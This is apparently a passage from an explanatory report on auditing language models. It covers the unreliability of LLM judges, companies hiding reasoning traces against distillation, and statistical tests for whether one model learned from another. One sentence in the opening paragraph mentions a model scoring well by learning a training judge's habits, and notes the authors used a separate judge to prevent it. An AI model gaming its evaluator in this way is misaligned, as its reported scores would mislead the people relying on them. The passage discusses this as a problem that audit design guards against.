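Better judges reduce these errors without removing them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model changed its verdict 32% of the time when the answers appeared in a different order, and stronger MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. Adding judges helped little when they tended to make the same mistakes, and even judges from different companies didn't make independent errors if they all had the same prompt. A panel of four judges may therefore provide much less information than four independent opinions. Phan and colleagues used one company's model as the judge during training and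 another's for the final evaluation, so that their model couldn't do well only by learning the first judge's habits.

### When the traces are hidden

The experiments with exchanged traces require the traces' text, which leading companies often hide or release only as summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, sets out a policy of protecting exact reasoning traces from people who want to train other models on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the use of such traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

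One of OpenAI's safeguards would directly block swapping traces. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the API ties protected reasoning to the messages before it and drops the reasoning if someone edits one of them. An auditor who wants to keep a trace while changing the party named in the question has to make such an edit.

O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. For social and political bias, losing the experiments may matter more than losing the chance to read the traces, because Gema and colleagues found that access to traces improved a strong judge's detection of politically tailored answers by at most two points. A summary serves neither purpose well, because it may leave out slanted material or add a slant.

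Outsiders can still compare matched gaps in final answers. If the service has a setting without thinking, they can also measure whether thinking changes the gap. But they usually have no access to a commercial product's untouched base or to a self-distilled control, so they can test only two of the four models, the source and the product. If both show the same bias, they may have learned it from similar web pages rather than the product getting it from the source. A developer could run the full test privately, or give an auditor access to the missing models and the traces.

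### Inferring whether one model learned from another

An outsider may not know which model is the source. Distillation inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether its developer trained it on another model's output. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, treat this as a statistical test. They train two groups of comparison models, called shadow models, from the same base model and on the same questions. One group learns from the suspected teacher's reasoning traces and the other from ordinary reference answers.

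They then measure how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's traces, token by token, and do the same for the suspect. With $M$ independent shadow models, of which $k$ match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

A low value means that a model without access to the teacher would rarely resemble it so closely. With 50 independent shadow models, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

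One trial used a Qwen teacher, Llama models as suspects, and 500 questions. Judged on a single answer, a model trained on the teacher's text ranked above an independent one only about two thirds of the time. Combining the answers to all 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. Students trained on paraphrased traces were harder to distinguish, but the method still flagged them at the 5% level.

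The trial depended on favourable conditions. The audit questions came from the suspect model's own training data, and the suspects were trained the same way as the shadow models. A company that thinks its model was copied might find the right questions in its API logs, which an outside auditor doesn't have. The method also needs the teacher's full traces. Anyone can generate these with downloadable models such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but only OpenAI has unrestricted access to the traces of its closed models. Hiding traces therefore protects a company from unauthorised students, but also prevents others from checking which models learned from its model.

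Other methods address parts of the problem. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect's predictions with a reference, because a model predicts text from its training data better than other text. It also describes watermarking, in which the teacher's owner hides a detectable signal in the teacher's output beforehand. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify which data a student learned from, using the probabilities of the tokens the student generates. This could help an auditor who doesn't have the original list of questions.

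A positive result from distillation inference would show that a product learned from a particular model, but not that it acquired that model's bias. CTGT's student learned from DeepSeek's text, but its measured censorship didn't increase. A tester can use distillation inference to choose which source to include in the four-model comparison, but still needs the matched pairs to measure what the student acquired from that source.
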